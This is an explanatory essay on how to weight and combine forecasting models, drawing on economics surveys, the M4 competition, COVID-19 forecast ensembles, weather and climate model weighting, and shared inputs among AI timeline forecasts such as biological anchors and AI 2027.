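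Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten economic models under 12 scenarios. Under the reference scenario, the models' average price for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper quotes an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

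Draper recalculated the forecast with all 12 scenarios, giving the reference scenario a probability of 32%, and added a prediction error of 25% around each model's price. The standard deviation rose to about $30. Of the total variance of 895, differences between scenarios contributed 354, differences between models contributed 363, and prediction error contributed 178. The original interval included only the differences between models under one scenario.

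The wider forecast would have encouraged more caution, but it still did badly. Its 90% interval ran from $20 to $92, which lowered the bottom by $7 and raised the top by $41. Even its 1st percentile, $14, was above the actual price, and its median was still $39. Draper says that one scenario resembled what happened, but the lowest of the 12 scenario averages was $29. The experts' report had concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would. Because the added scenarios were built largely on that expectation, they widened the forecast mostly toward higher prices.

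Draper also chose the scenario probabilities and the prediction error himself, years after the event. He reports that other scenario probabilities gave similar results and argues that forecasters could have done the whole calculation in 1980.

Forecasters cannot include every possible model. Draper shows why with a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes. A fully general model has to assign a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences, which takes 1,023 separate numbers. Assuming that the outcomes are independent and all have the same probability of being "yes" reduces this to one number. Each further observation roughly doubles how many numbers the general model needs, so there can never be enough data to estimate them all. Forecasters therefore have to give zero probability to most possible models, and if the true model is one of those, neither part of the variance will reflect the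 omission.

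## Do fitted weights beat a plain average in practice?

Weights fitted to past performance often fail to beat a plain average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the best weights are rarely exactly equal and past outcomes should help a forecaster estimate them, even though they can't reveal a model that nobody has thought of.

The name comes from Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast economic growth with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, using up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable, and on average they did worse than extrapolating from past growth. Combinations often did better than that extrapolation. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, reacted least to how well each forecast had recently done. Stock and Watson found this hard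 to explain with the standard theory, which assumes that the economy behaves in a stable way.

### The cost of estimating weights

The most common explanation is that forecasters must estimate the weights from a limited number of past outcomes, and the errors in those estimates reduce accuracy more than better weights would improve it. Smith and Wallis (2009) supported this in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* with simulations and a reanalysis of some of Stock and Watson's results.

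With two models and a weight of w on the first, the variance of the combined error is

V(w) = V* + (w − w*)² × D

Here w* is the best weight, V* is the variance at that weight, and D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights raise the variance above V* by (½ − w*)² × D. An estimated weight raises it by the estimate's average squared distance from w*, also times D. So estimating the weight helps only if that average is smaller than (½ − w*)².

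How many past outcomes does that take? If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one question to the next, fitting the weight by regression to n resolved questions raises the variance by V*/(n − 2) on average. The table gives the smallest n at which the fitted weight beats equal weights, for pairs of models with different own errors:

| Own errors of the two models | Best weight on the better model | No shared error | Shared error of 4 years | Shared error of 8 years |
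|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3.5 years | 0.58 | 44 | 173 | 559 |
| 2 and 3 years | 0.69 | 8 | 42 | 141 |
| 2 and 6 years | 0.90 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

A shared error makes the best weights much harder to find, though it doesn't change them. It adds the same noise to both models' results on every past question, so you need far more questions to tell which model is better. The potential gain stays the same, because the shared error cancels out of D.

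Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, ran a million simulated forecasts with weights estimated from 30 observations. They tried two ways of estimating the weights. One used the full formula for the best weights, including the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. The other ignored the correlation and used only the size of each forecast's past errors. These are the changes in error variance compared with equal weights, for three of their cases:

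| True best weight on the first forecast | Ignoring the correlation | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.2% | +3.8% |
| 0.28 | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.16 | −14.3% | −15.6% |

When equal weights were best, the full formula could only make the combined forecast less accurate than a plain average. When the best weight on one forecast was 0.28, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the formula was clearly better only when one forecast was much worse than the other. Ignoring the correlations was safer because it leaves less to estimate, and Smith and Wallis also recommend it. When the models share an error, ignoring the correlations also moves the weights closer to equality, which helps when there are few past outcomes.

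This explanation works only if the possible gain from better weights is small, as *Forecast combinations* points out. There is no gain if all the forecasts have the same error variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation, because equal weights are then best. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a related result for whole distributions. Under a family of scoring rules that doesn't include the log score, if all the forecasts are expected to perform equally well, the best weights maximise disagreement within the pool. Near-copies therefore get less weight under this rule too.

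Estimation error may not fully explain why fitted weights fail to beat a plain average. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the relationships behind the data can change suddenly, so weights that were right for the past are wrong for the future. More data from before the change wouldn't help. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute much of the puzzle to the tests. They show that the usual way of building combinations leaves tests with little power to detect that fitted weights are better. On this view, researchers sometimes keep the plain average because the tests missed a real gain. That is a fair criticism, although a gain too small to detect in decades of data is unlikely to matter much to someone making one forecast.

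### Surveys of professional forecasters

Much of the evidence comes from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of economists. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested several kinds of fitted weights on the survey's forecasts. Few beat the plain average for economic growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, but someone who tries many methods will find a few that win by luck. After correcting for this, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming that the gains would last.

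*No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (Su, 2021) used growth forecasts from 21 of the survey's experts for the 35 quarters from early 2012 to the third quarter of 2020. The experts' errors had similar variances and correlations of around 0.995 with each other. By the formula for the effective number of models, 21 experts with that correlation are equivalent to 1.005 independent ones. Under the same assumptions as before, fitting 21 separate weights to 35 outcomes by regression would raise the error variance to about 2.4 times its minimum, while even the best weights could give only a tiny improvement over a plain average.

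The correlation is probably so high partly because the sample includes the collapse in output at the start of the pandemic. The experts all missed it because they had made their forecasts six to eight months earlier, and a few very large shared errors can dominate a correlation over 35 quarters. Su also replaced missing forecasts with the average of the others, which makes the experts look slightly more alike.

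Methods that start from equal weights and move away only when the data clearly favour it have done better. One version chooses the weights that maximise

total log score − λ × Σ (wₖ − 1/K)²

for K forecasts. If λ is zero, this is simply fitting the weights to past log scores, and as λ grows the weights approach 1/K. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, report that combinations of this general kind predicted eurozone inflation better than every individual forecaster did, including the one who turned out to be best. From the 2008 recession onwards, their method mostly shifted probability from the middle of the distribution to the tails, because the forecasters had been overconfident. Beating individuals is an easier test than beating their average, though.

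*Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020) tests weighting methods on growth forecasts from 23 experts over 70 survey rounds. A standard method of selecting and weighting the experts didn't beat the plain average, but a method that pulled the weights towards a simple pattern did. Su's method pulls weights towards equality, then favours whichever groups of experts have recently done well. It matched the plain average before the pandemic and beat it during the recession, though its errors still jumped when the recession began. Luo and colleagues' method, which changes the weights over time, also beat equal weights for monthly oil prices.

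A plain average can be hard to beat and still use the evidence badly. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, explains why using a case where each forecaster has one public piece of information and one private piece. Suppose there are ten forecasters and all eleven pieces are equally precise. Each forecaster sensibly weights their two pieces equally. The average of their forecasts then gives the public piece half the weight, although it should get one eleventh. The average has about three times the error variance of a forecast that weights all eleven pieces equally.

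No set of weights that sums to one across the ten forecasts can fix this, because the public piece makes up half of every forecast. The solution is to add an eleventh forecast that uses only the public information and give it a negative weight. In this example, the average gets a weight of 1.82 and the public forecast gets −0.82. Wallis describes how Crowe estimated a correction of this kind from growth forecasts for 38 countries between 1989 and 2006. It would have cut the typical error in 2007 and 2008 by about 5%. Crowe could estimate it because he had a long record of the average forecast's errors and month-to-month changes.

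### The M4 competition and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The M4 competition tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series of business, economic and other data. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. An entry by Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the median of four standard methods, with no fitted weights, and finished sixth.

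The second-placed entry used fitted weights and beat the competition's benchmark, a plain average of three simple methods, by about 7%. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues trained an algorithm to choose weights for nine methods from features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. The benchmark averaged a different set of methods, so the weights may not explain the whole gain. Unlike the economists in the last section, the entrants could hold back the end of each series and learn from tens of thousands of known outcomes which method works on which kind of data.

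The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had many outcomes too, but its conditions kept changing. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the combined forecast of deaths with 27 individual models in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, while a third of the models did no better than a naive baseline.

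The Hub's researchers also tested whether to weight the models by their recent records. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (2023), Ray, Brooks and colleagues recommend an equally weighted median of the forecasts as a good general choice. The models' relative performance was unstable, and occasionally one produced a forecast badly out of line with the reported data. Such a forecast can shift a mean much more than a median. Fitted weights could help when some groups had consistently done well.

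Neither fitted weights nor a plain average helps much when most models miss the same turning point. If every forecast is too low, any average of them with positive weights will also be too low. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined 24 teams' forecasts of weekly cases. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the actual number less than half the time.

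### Why fitted weights work for weather

Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day. In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) forecast temperatures in the Pacific Northwest two days ahead, from January to June 2000. They used a small set of runs of one weather model, each with different starting conditions. The runs usually differed too little, so the actual temperature fell outside their range too often.

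Their method works in three steps:

1. Correct each run's forecast for its average error in recent weeks.
2. Put a normal distribution around each corrected forecast.
3. Choose the weights and the width of the distributions to fit the outcomes of the previous 25 days, and repeat this every day.

Although they call this Bayesian model averaging, the weights maximise the fit of the whole mixture, which makes the method closer to stacking.

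The resulting probabilities were much better calibrated than the raw runs. The 90% intervals were on average 66% narrower than those based only on how temperatures usually vary, and the typical error of the central forecast was 8% lower than that of the runs' plain average. These gains can't all be attributed to the weights, because the method also corrected biases and widened the distributions, which both address errors that the runs share.

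Twenty-five days is a short record, but each day provided temperatures from many places, and the weather model and the physics stayed the same from week to week. When conditions changed with the seasons, the forecasters could drop the old data and refit. An error that all the runs shared on Monday would show up by Wednesday and affect the correction for the following days.

### Language models as forecasters

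Running one language model repeatedly can also produce many forecasts of the same event. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model search the news independently and each give a probability. Single runs were unstable; one might, for example, miss an important article or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate. The plain mean of the runs was much more reliable, and many elaborate ways of merging them failed to beat it.

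One failed method had a language model read all the forecasts, judge their merits and give a final probability. It was substantially less accurate than the mean because the model gave outliers too much weight. Alur and colleagues instead adopted a version in which a model looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches for more information about them. The improvement came from this new evidence rather than from better weights on the old forecasts.

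The runs share the model's training, the instructions and the news sources, so they are less independent than ten forecasters with different training might be. They differ only in what they happen to search for and in the randomness of the model's output, and averaging removes errors that come from those differences. If the correlation between the runs' errors were 0.8, ten runs would be equivalent to 1.22 independent ones and an unlimited number to 1.25, so adding runs beyond ten would gain almost nothing.

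Alur and colleagues also found an error that averaging doesn't fix. Language models give forecasts that are too close to 50%, so an event that deserves 85% may get 60%, and if every run gives 60%, the mean is 60% too. The researchers corrected this by extremizing, which moves forecasts away from 50%, and they had enough resolved questions to justify doing so. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, their system was slightly less accurate than the market's prices, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. A somewhat worse forecast from a different source can add information that more runs of the same model can't.

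Using models from several companies makes the errors less alike, but perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Both studies used tests with known answers, so the correlation for forecasts could be higher or lower.

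### Weights for AI timeline models

AI timeline models have none of the conditions that made fitted weights work for weather forecasts. No question about the arrival of an automated coder has resolved, so n in the first table is zero. If two models had own errors of 3 and 3.5 years and a shared error of 4 years, fitted weights would need 173 resolved questions of the same kind to beat equal weights. Benchmark scores provide more outcomes, but several growth curves fit METR's scores about equally well.

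This makes small differences in weight between timeline models hard to justify, so equal weights are a better starting point. A forecaster who gives one model 0.35 and another 0.25 is claiming a difference that economists with 35 quarters of data usually couldn't establish.

Equal weights aren't always a safe default, though. The evidence for them comes mostly from forecasters of similar quality, like the economists in the European survey, and timeline models differ much more in quality. Claeskens and colleagues found large gains from unequal weights when one forecast was much worse than the other, and the case in the third row of the first table needs only a handful of outcomes for the same reason. Someone with a strong argument that a model is badly flawed should give it little weight or drop it, without waiting for a track record.

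The result of equal weighting also depends on how we count the models. For the five models in Epoch AI's review, the staff's average weights gave a 29% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while equal weights give 20%. If we treat the two models that rely on historical base rates as one family and split a single share between them, we get 22%. We have no resolved forecasts to help us choose between these numbers, so a forecaster who prefers 29% needs a reason to think that the biological anchors model is much better than the other four.

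## How do climate scientists weight models that share code and ideas?

Climate scientists have also struggled since the 1990s to decide what counts as a separate model. Research groups run the same experiments on their own climate models, for example with the same future emissions, and send the results to a shared archive, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on these results. Until its sixth assessment, it nearly always gave every model equal weight, even though many of the models are closely related.

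### An ensemble of opportunity

The CMIP archive contains models from whichever groups had the resources and interest to take part. Researchers call it an "ensemble of opportunity" because nobody chose the models to cover the range of plausible ways the climate could behave. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, the groups share scientific literature, ideas for representing particular processes, the observations they check their models against, and sometimes sections of code. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) point out in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that few groups have the resources to develop every part of a climate model, so groups borrow components or develop them jointly. When several models use the same atmosphere component, the average counts that component and its errors several times.

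Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *Model Independence Day*, describes two ways in which agreement between climate models can mislead. Two models may be essentially the same model under different names, as happened in CMIP's fifth phase (CMIP5), or two groups may work entirely separately and still build in the same false assumption. He also reports that the average of several models usually matches observations better than any single model does, but stops improving after 10 or 15 models. If the models' errors were independent and unbiased, they would keep cancelling as more models were added.

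Picking models only for how well they match observations doesn't solve the problem. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by Herger and others, who found that the average of models picked this way could be less accurate than the average of models picked at random. Presumably some of the best performers were related and had the same errors.

### What would make two models independent?

In statistics, two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Climate models can't meet this standard and shouldn't, because good models all resemble the same planet. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore look for independence only where observations leave room for different approaches. It isn't a concern if several models use the standard equations of fluid motion. But clouds form on scales much smaller than a model's grid cells, so modellers have to use approximate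 formulas for them, and models that share a formula may also share its errors.

Researchers have tried several ways to measure independence, including tracing each model's history. Boé counted how many main components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models shared, and found that even one identical component made their results measurably more alike. But modellers often don't publish their code, and Boé had to judge from version numbers whether two components were the same. Two groups may also tune the same component differently.

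Another way is to ignore the models' history and measure the distance between their outputs, such as their maps of average temperature. This needs no access to code, and researchers can treat the observations as one more map. However, two models can produce similar maps through different mechanisms, or because both are close to the truth.

Others compare the models' errors instead, which requires deciding how correlated the errors of two independent models should be. One view is that they should be uncorrelated. Each model is then the truth plus its own random error, and the average approaches the truth as more models are added.

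The other answer is 0.5. The climate fluctuates chaotically, so even a perfect model wouldn't reproduce the timing of every warm and cool year. On this view, the real climate is one random draw from the histories that physics allows, and each model run is another. If each draw has variance v, a model's error is the difference between its draw and the real one, and has variance 2v. Any two models' errors share the real-world draw, so their covariance is v and their correlation is v/2v, or 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of models, averaging these models is never worth more than averaging two with independent errors, even though none of them is flawed.

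The right answer depends on the forecast. It is zero for an average over a period so long that chance hardly affects it, and 0.5 for the temperature in a particular year. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that a model is dependent or independent only relative to the other models in the set and the question being asked.

### The weighting formula

Knutti and colleagues combine a model's fit to observations with its distance from the other models. Before scaling the weights to sum to one, they give model i

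wᵢ = e^(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

where the sum runs over all the other models.

- Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and the observations, for example the root-mean-square difference between two temperature maps.
- Sᵢⱼ is the same kind of distance between model i and model j.
- σ_D and σ_S set how small a distance has to be to count as close.

The numerator measures fit and is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 at a distance of σ_D and 0.02 at twice that distance. The denominator counts how many times the model appears in the set. The model itself contributes 1, an exact copy adds another 1, and a very different model adds almost nothing.

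Suppose models A and B are identical, model C is very different from both, and all three fit the observations equally well. The numerators are then equal, so we can set them to 1. The denominators are 2 for A and B and 1 for C, which gives relative weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 when scaled to sum to 1. A and B together count as much as C, whereas equal weights would give them two thirds of the total. If A and B instead differed by σ_S, each would have a relative weight of 1/1.37, or 0.73, and together they would get 59% of the total.

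The formula can also penalise models for being right. If two groups independently build perfect models, both models match the observations exactly, but they also match each other, so each gets a relative weight of 0.5. An isolated model at a distance of 0.83σ_D from the observations would get the same weight. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that in their data the models are much further from the observations than duplicates are from one another, so converging on the truth can't yet be the main reason models look alike. This reply will weaken as models improve, and Abramowitz and colleagues say it is unclear what to do then.

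Someone also has to choose σ_D. A large value brings the weights close to equality, and a small one puts nearly all the weight on a few models. Knutti and colleagues set it by treating each model in turn as the truth and using the others to predict its future. They wanted the 90% range of the weighted forecast to contain the "true" future about 90% of the time, and the smallest σ_D that achieved this was 0.37. When they repeated the exercise with only one model per institution, σ_D rose to 0.57, which would make the forecast ranges about 20% wider. Relatives had probably made the first test too easy, because a model's future is easier to predict when a near-copy of it is in the set. (Knutti and colleagues think the wider ranges may be too cautious.)

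They applied the formula to Arctic sea ice. Some models have almost no September ice today, and others have more in 2100 than the Arctic has now, so equal weights are hard to defend. With moderate emissions, the weighted forecast for September 2100 is nearly ice-free, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support any conclusion. Collins, in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, calls the method "a step forward but not the final word". He points out that sea ice is a favourable case, because the models' known errors are strongly related to what the researchers want to predict.

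### A test with a model in place of reality

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, applied the method to global temperature and 33 models from CMIP's sixth phase (CMIP6), then the newest. They measured fit with five maps for 1980–2014, including temperature, air pressure and the temperature trend, and measured similarity with two.

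The hardest choice was how much to rely on the past trend. It is the measure most closely related to future warming, but it is noisy. Runs of a single model with slightly different starting conditions can differ in their trends about as much as different models do. In Herger's tests, choosing models by their past trend improved the fit to the past but not the predictions. Brunner and colleagues let the trend determine half of the fit score, because combining it with other measures gave good results with less risk of bad ones.

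Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so they used 27 older CMIP5 models as substitutes for reality. For each one, they

1. took its output for 1980–2014 as if it were the observed climate
2. weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched it, leaving out its direct successors
3. compared the weighted forecast with the older model's own projections for the middle and end of the century.

On average, the weighted forecasts scored about 17% better than the unweighted forecasts on a measure of how far a whole distribution is from the outcome. Weighting made the forecast worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, the weights shifted the forecast towards less warming, but the substitute for reality warmed more than the unweighted average. The largest gains often came from substitutes that were far from the CMIP6 average. The real climate is probably closer to that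 average, partly because modellers tune their models to real observations, so the typical gain in reality may be smaller.

When Brunner and colleagues used the similarity measure to draw a family tree, models with the same origin or known shared components always ended up in the same group. To check the weights, they added one run of an existing model as if it were a new model. For MIROC6, which has no close relatives in the set, the original's weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. For MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which has many relatives, the original's weight fell by only about 20%, as it would if the denominator of its weight rose from 4 to 5. Several other models also lost weight. Most of them share components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, but one, MRI-ESM2-0, has no obvious connection to it, which shows that similar output doesn't always come from shared code.

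With real observations, the best-performing model received about four times the weight it would have had under equal weighting, and the three worst received less than a twentieth of theirs. Four of the five models with the lowest weights were among those that warm fastest as carbon dioxide rises. Weighting therefore lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 under very high emissions from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, but hardly changed the lower end of the range.

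### What the test can't detect

These tests use a climate model as a stand-in for the real climate. Researchers are therefore only comparing models with one another, and any error the models all share cancels out. If every model leaves out the same feedback, the weighted forecast can predict each stand-in accurately and still be wrong about the Earth. Using previous-generation models as stand-ins helps only a little, because many of the new models descend from them. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call such tests necessary but not sufficient.

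Weights based on real observations don't remove the shared error either. Suppose every model's temperature map has the same mismatch with the observations, with a mean square of b², and model i also has a mismatch of its own with a mean square of dᵢ². If the two are unrelated, then

Dᵢ² = b² + dᵢ²

Every numerator in the formula now contains the factor e^(−b²/σ_D²), which cancels when we scale the weights to sum to one. The denominators don't change either. (Knutti and colleagues divide the distances by their median when they combine several maps, so a large common mismatch would push their weights towards equality.)

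A researcher can notice a large b, because all the models will fit badly, but today's maps won't show an error that only matters in a much warmer world.

Observations can help when models have the same bias to different degrees, as they did with recent warming, because scientists can then give more weight to the less affected models.

### One model, one vote

Critics call equal weighting "model democracy". According to Knutti and colleagues, it assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that their range represents our uncertainty. They think none of these assumptions is strictly true. The range could be too wide if the set contains a plainly unrealistic model (their example is a model of Venus), or too narrow if every model leaves out the same process.

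Defenders of equal weights reasonably reply that nobody knows how to convert a model's fit to past data, such as rainfall, into the right amount of trust in its projections. Weather forecasters can learn this from daily results, but climate scientists can't. Aggressive weighting may also produce an overconfident forecast that depends on one or two models. Some people also think it's inappropriate for an international assessment to drop a group's model.

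Knutti and colleagues answer that researchers should look for models that are adequate for a particular prediction rather than the best model overall. They also argue that weighting by an irrelevant measure of fit does little harm if there are many models, since it amounts to assigning the weights at random. Consistent with this, Schmidt found that hundreds of papers select or weight models, and almost all of them get a projection very similar to that of the full set. He suspects this is because researchers often don't check whether their measure is related to the quantity they are predicting.

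Abramowitz and colleagues discourage weighting models unless researchers have tested the weights on data they didn't use to set them. For general purposes, they recommend using one model per institution, which needs no formula. Researchers would still have to remove near-copies from other institutions and keep models from the same institution that are really different. For example, the two MIROC models in CMIP6 come from the same centre, but in Brunner and colleagues' family tree they are far from each other and even further from all the other models.

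### Hot models

This dispute became more urgent when groups submitted their CMIP6 results. In about 20% of the models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 5 °C or more, according to Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. The IPCC responded by no longer treating all the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. It published "assessed" warming instead, which combines the models with evidence from ancient climates, observed temperatures, ocean heat and studies of physical processes, as Lange (2022) summarises in *Too Hot To Be True*. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) compares the IPCC's figures with those from a group of CMIP6 models:

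| Emissions | IPCC median | IPCC 5–95% range | CMIP6 median | CMIP6 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.4 °C | 2.29 °C | 1.46–2.96 °C |
| Intermediate | 2.7 °C | 2.1–3.5 °C | 3.09 °C | 2.25–4.07 °C |
| High | 3.6 °C | 2.8–4.6 °C | 4.30 °C | 3.21–5.66 °C |

People who study the effects of climate change may need daily extremes or rainfall in one region, which the assessed global temperatures don't supply, as Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains. Many kept averaging all the CMIP6 models, which makes damage appear earlier and larger. In the 2022 *Nature* comment *Climate simulations*, Hausfather and others urged them to follow the IPCC and stop giving hot models equal weight.

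The same group later suggested screening as a simpler option that doesn't require calculating weights. *How to judge a model beauty contest?* describes the rule, which is to drop every model whose transient climate response is outside 1.4–2.2 °C. Transient climate response is the warming reached by the time slowly rising carbon dioxide has doubled. But 1.4–2.2 °C is only a 66% range, so there could be up to about a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside it, and the screened set has no models for those cases.

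*How to judge a model beauty contest?* raises a different objection. Modellers adjust uncertain coefficients until a model matches observations, so errors in its clouds may cancel errors elsewhere. The model can then reproduce recent warming and still go wrong in a warmer climate, where the errors may no longer cancel. A model with better cloud physics but less successful tuning might fail the screen. If the screen became standard, modellers would also have a reason to tune their models to pass it. The essay suggests minimum standards on several measures instead, with no extra credit for exceeding them.

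Other researchers want to keep the hot models. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that hot simulations are still useful for exploring the effects of very high warming. Researchers can use them this way and still give them low weights in an average. An engineer can test a flood barrier against a hot model's rainfall without assuming that such rainfall is likely, but giving hot models full weight in an average does assume that.

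CMIP is now in its seventh phase. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that weighting models by performance and independence has shown promise for specific applications, but that scientists still don't agree on how to use observations of today's climate to constrain projections more broadly. Rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extremes remain difficult. Collins warned about rainfall in 2017, because the models share some large biases and in places disagree on whether rainfall will increase or decrease.

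Researchers also disagree about which similarities to penalise. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights models by how well they predict observations held back from the fitting. It also describes an existing scheme that reduces a model's weight for resembling other models in its projections of the future as well as its simulation of the past. This stops a family of related models from dominating the forecast, but it also reduces the weight of models that agree about the future because they are right.

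## Which assumptions do AI timeline models share?

AI forecasters have no shared archive like the one climate scientists use to compare their models' output, but many publish their inputs, so we can trace by hand which ones several models share. The best-documented models share many inputs, including a few numbers that can move all their forecast dates by years.

### Forecasts based on computing power

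The oldest quantitative forecasts come from compute models based on the brain. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human level on supercomputers by 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project.

In her biological anchors report of 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. She considered several possible requirements, or anchors, ranging from the computation in one human lifetime to that in the whole of evolution, and gave each a weight. She then projected how falling hardware prices, rising spending and better algorithms would increase the computation available. Forecasters call the total effective compute, because a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as more chips. Her median was 2050. (This is the model to which Epoch AI's staff gave half the weight in their review.)

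Cotra's weights cover uncertainty about how much compute is required, but all the anchors use the same projection of effective compute. Suppose one anchor is 8 orders of magnitude above today's level and another is 16. If effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, developers reach them in 20 and 40 years. If it grows by 0.5, they take 16 and 32 years. An error in the growth rate therefore moves both dates in the same direction. Putting more weight on the nearer anchor reduces the resulting error in the combined date, but no set of positive weights removes it.

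Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model sets the requirement in the same way as Cotra's and adds a feedback loop. Davidson divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI does more of the tasks, research speeds up, algorithms improve and effective compute grows faster. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. The AI Futures Project reports that, with newer figures, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that also takes its requirement from biological anchors, gives 2034.

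In 2023, the ten-year gap between Cotra's 2050 and Davidson's 2040 was a poor measure of the uncertainty. Updating the growth figures moved Davidson's date by about ten years, and Sarma and colleagues report that similar updates moved Cotra's estimates earlier too. They add that nobody has systematically replicated either model.

### The two methods behind AI 2027

By 2025, forecasters could also extrapolate from tests of AI systems on coding work. In April of that year, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research, along with several supporting forecasts. One of these, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human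 research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or AI companies.

Their time-horizon method starts from METR's estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. It has four steps:

1. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs.
2. Extend METR's trend to that point. Lifland and Jurkovic used a doubling time of 4.5 months, which lies between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.
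3. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better systems internally than they release.
4. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

Their benchmarks-and-gaps method starts at a later point, when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The forecasters then list what such a system would still lack, and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each gap represents. Three professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch also took part. These are the median estimates:

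| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | FutureSearch | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 months | 12.7 months | METR's time-horizon trend |
| Work on large codebases | 3 | 11 | Trends on METR's tasks |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 | Results on RE-Bench |
| Handle several linked projects | 1.4 | 2 | Overlap with the skills above |
| Learn a company's own projects | 1.7 | 2.4 | How quickly developers can specialise a model |
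| Work faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 13.5 | Trends in AI prices |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 | Judgment |

The first three rows are based largely on METR's data, and they account for 27 of the roughly 42 months in Lifland's column. (Adding medians only roughly approximates the median of the total.) Both methods also use the same range for METR's doubling time, the same probabilities for the shape of the trend, and the same calculation of how much AI speeds up research. The time-horizon method's estimate for speed and cost is a reduced version of the one in the table.

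In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one ability is hard to develop, the others probably are too. Their write-up has no similar adjustment for correlation between the two methods.

Lifland's median was August 2027 with the time-horizon method and December 2028 with benchmarks and gaps, a difference of 16 months. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reports that Jurkovic got October 2027 and FutureSearch got January 2032, both using benchmarks and gaps. The difference between these two forecasters was more than four years, about three times the difference between Lifland's two methods. Jurkovic worked at METR, so his forecast was hardly an independent check on METR's data.

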